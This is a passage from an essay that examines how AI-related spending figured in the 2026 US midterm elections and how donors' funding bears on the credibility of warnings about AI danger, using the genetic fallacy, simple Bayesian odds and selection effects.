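The November 2026 midterm results gave each side more evidence to choose from. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Future of Life Institute published a statement by Kleinman (2026), *The pro-human movement is winning*. Writing in TIME, Chow (2026) attributed Democratic victories partly to voters' anger about data centres in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

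All these readings have the same confounder, which is that Democrats won by such wide margins that many Republicans would have lost regardless of what AI groups did. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same about issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

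Win rates are just as easy to misread. Fairshake, a network of super PACs for the cryptocurrency industry, claimed success in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The network had raised its win rate by giving small sums to favourites.

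Advocates of AI regulation should also question evidence that favours their own side. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it striking that a committee supporting such candidates won all six races in which it spent money. The committee could have been effective, or it could have chosen candidates who were already likely to win. To their credit, Hiscott and Hendrycks add that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

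The elections are weak evidence about how much political money can achieve. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of late October, so most of it could not have changed who controlled Congress. But the spending does show that the safety side is not the only one with money.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Many arguments about the field's donors start as explanations of why people believe AI is dangerous and end as reasons to think it isn't. Philosophers call this the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but chemists confirmed the ring structure by experiment.

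In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) comes close to this mistake when she objects to a film that gives Yudkowsky, whom she describes as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, equal standing with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. That description may be a reason not to take his word on a technical question, but it doesn't answer his arguments, which would be just as good or bad if Li had made them.

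Gebru and Torres's history has a similar limit, because machines with badly chosen goals could be dangerous even if transhumanism descends from eugenics. The history is more relevant to their claim that discriminatory attitudes persist in these movements, which they also support by quoting leading members.

Origins matter more when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an expert then warns you about it. What you should conclude depends on how likely the expert was to give that warning if the system was dangerous, compared with if it was safe.

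- An independent expert would warn you 60% of the time if the system was dangerous and 20% of the time if it was safe. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.
- An expert whose job depends on public concern would warn you 90% of the time if it was dangerous and 60% if it was safe. The odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.
- A spokesperson who is under orders to warn you would do so in either case. The odds stay at 1 to 9, and the probability stays at 10%.

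When critics show that donors paid for a warning, that conflict of interest can be a reason to ignore the warning. But it doesn't lower the probability that the system is unsafe below 10%, because that would take some evidence that the system is safe.

By the same reasoning, only some parts of the AI safety case depend on trust. Anyone can check Stuart Russell's argument about a machine whose goal leaves out things people care about for mistakes, so it makes little difference who paid him. But Holden Karnofsky based his 2016 forecast on undocumented conversations, many of them with close friends, so outsiders could only decide how far to trust him. His friendships and later family ties to Anthropic's leaders are relevant to that decision, though they don't show that he was wrong.

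Donors can also fund people who are already convinced. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI and a donor hires 50 of those 100 for a new institute. Everyone there will be worried, although the donation has changed nobody's mind. It would be wrong to infer from their agreement that the money shaped their beliefs, or to count it as 50 independent confirmations, because the donor chose them for it. The early records show that conviction came first in at least one important case, since Jaan Tallinn accepted the argument before he paid anyone to work on it.

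People who worried early may also have been right for poor reasons. Someone who in 2005 expected powerful AI because of a favourite novel would look far-sighted today but would deserve little extra trust about what happens next. Early believers earn more trust if they made specific predictions and explained them at the time. Shane Legg's 2011 prediction that AI safety would stay on the fringe until AI advanced is a better credential than having been worried that year.

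### A test of fairness

A simple test of any of these accounts is whether its advocates would accept the same inference about their own side. Sacks reasons that public distrust of AI is artificial because billionaires paid for warnings about it. Billionaires have also paid for campaigns against AI rules. By his reasoning, any support those campaigns win is artificial too, but he would presumably say that his own supporters had heard a good case.

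Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2023, 26 times the half a billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt cites. Microsoft was paying for products and computing, not mainly for persuasion. But a reader who thinks that half a billion dollars can distort a public debate should at least consider how Microsoft's investment affected it.

Large foundations helped fund Gebru's institute, but that is no reason to doubt her and Joy Buolamwini's finding that facial analysis software works better for some people than for others. Others can check the error rates they measured. Experiments by AI safety researchers with grants from Moskovitz should be judged the same way if others can repeat them.

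People who favour the ideas explanation often defend early researchers by pointing out that they were sincere and had no product to sell. Their sincerity is a good answer to the accusation that they invented the danger for profit. If it were also evidence that the danger was real, there would be equally good evidence that AI will be safe, because some engineers sincerely believe that and did so before they owned any shares.

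Advocates of the progress explanation need to account for people who saw the same systems and reacted differently. If Bengio's alarm at GPT-4 is evidence that the systems justify alarm, a colleague's calm after using it is evidence against that. An advocate could reply that Bengio had read the safety literature and the colleague had not. That may be a fair reason to give Bengio's opinion more weight, but it makes the ideas in that literature part of the explanation.
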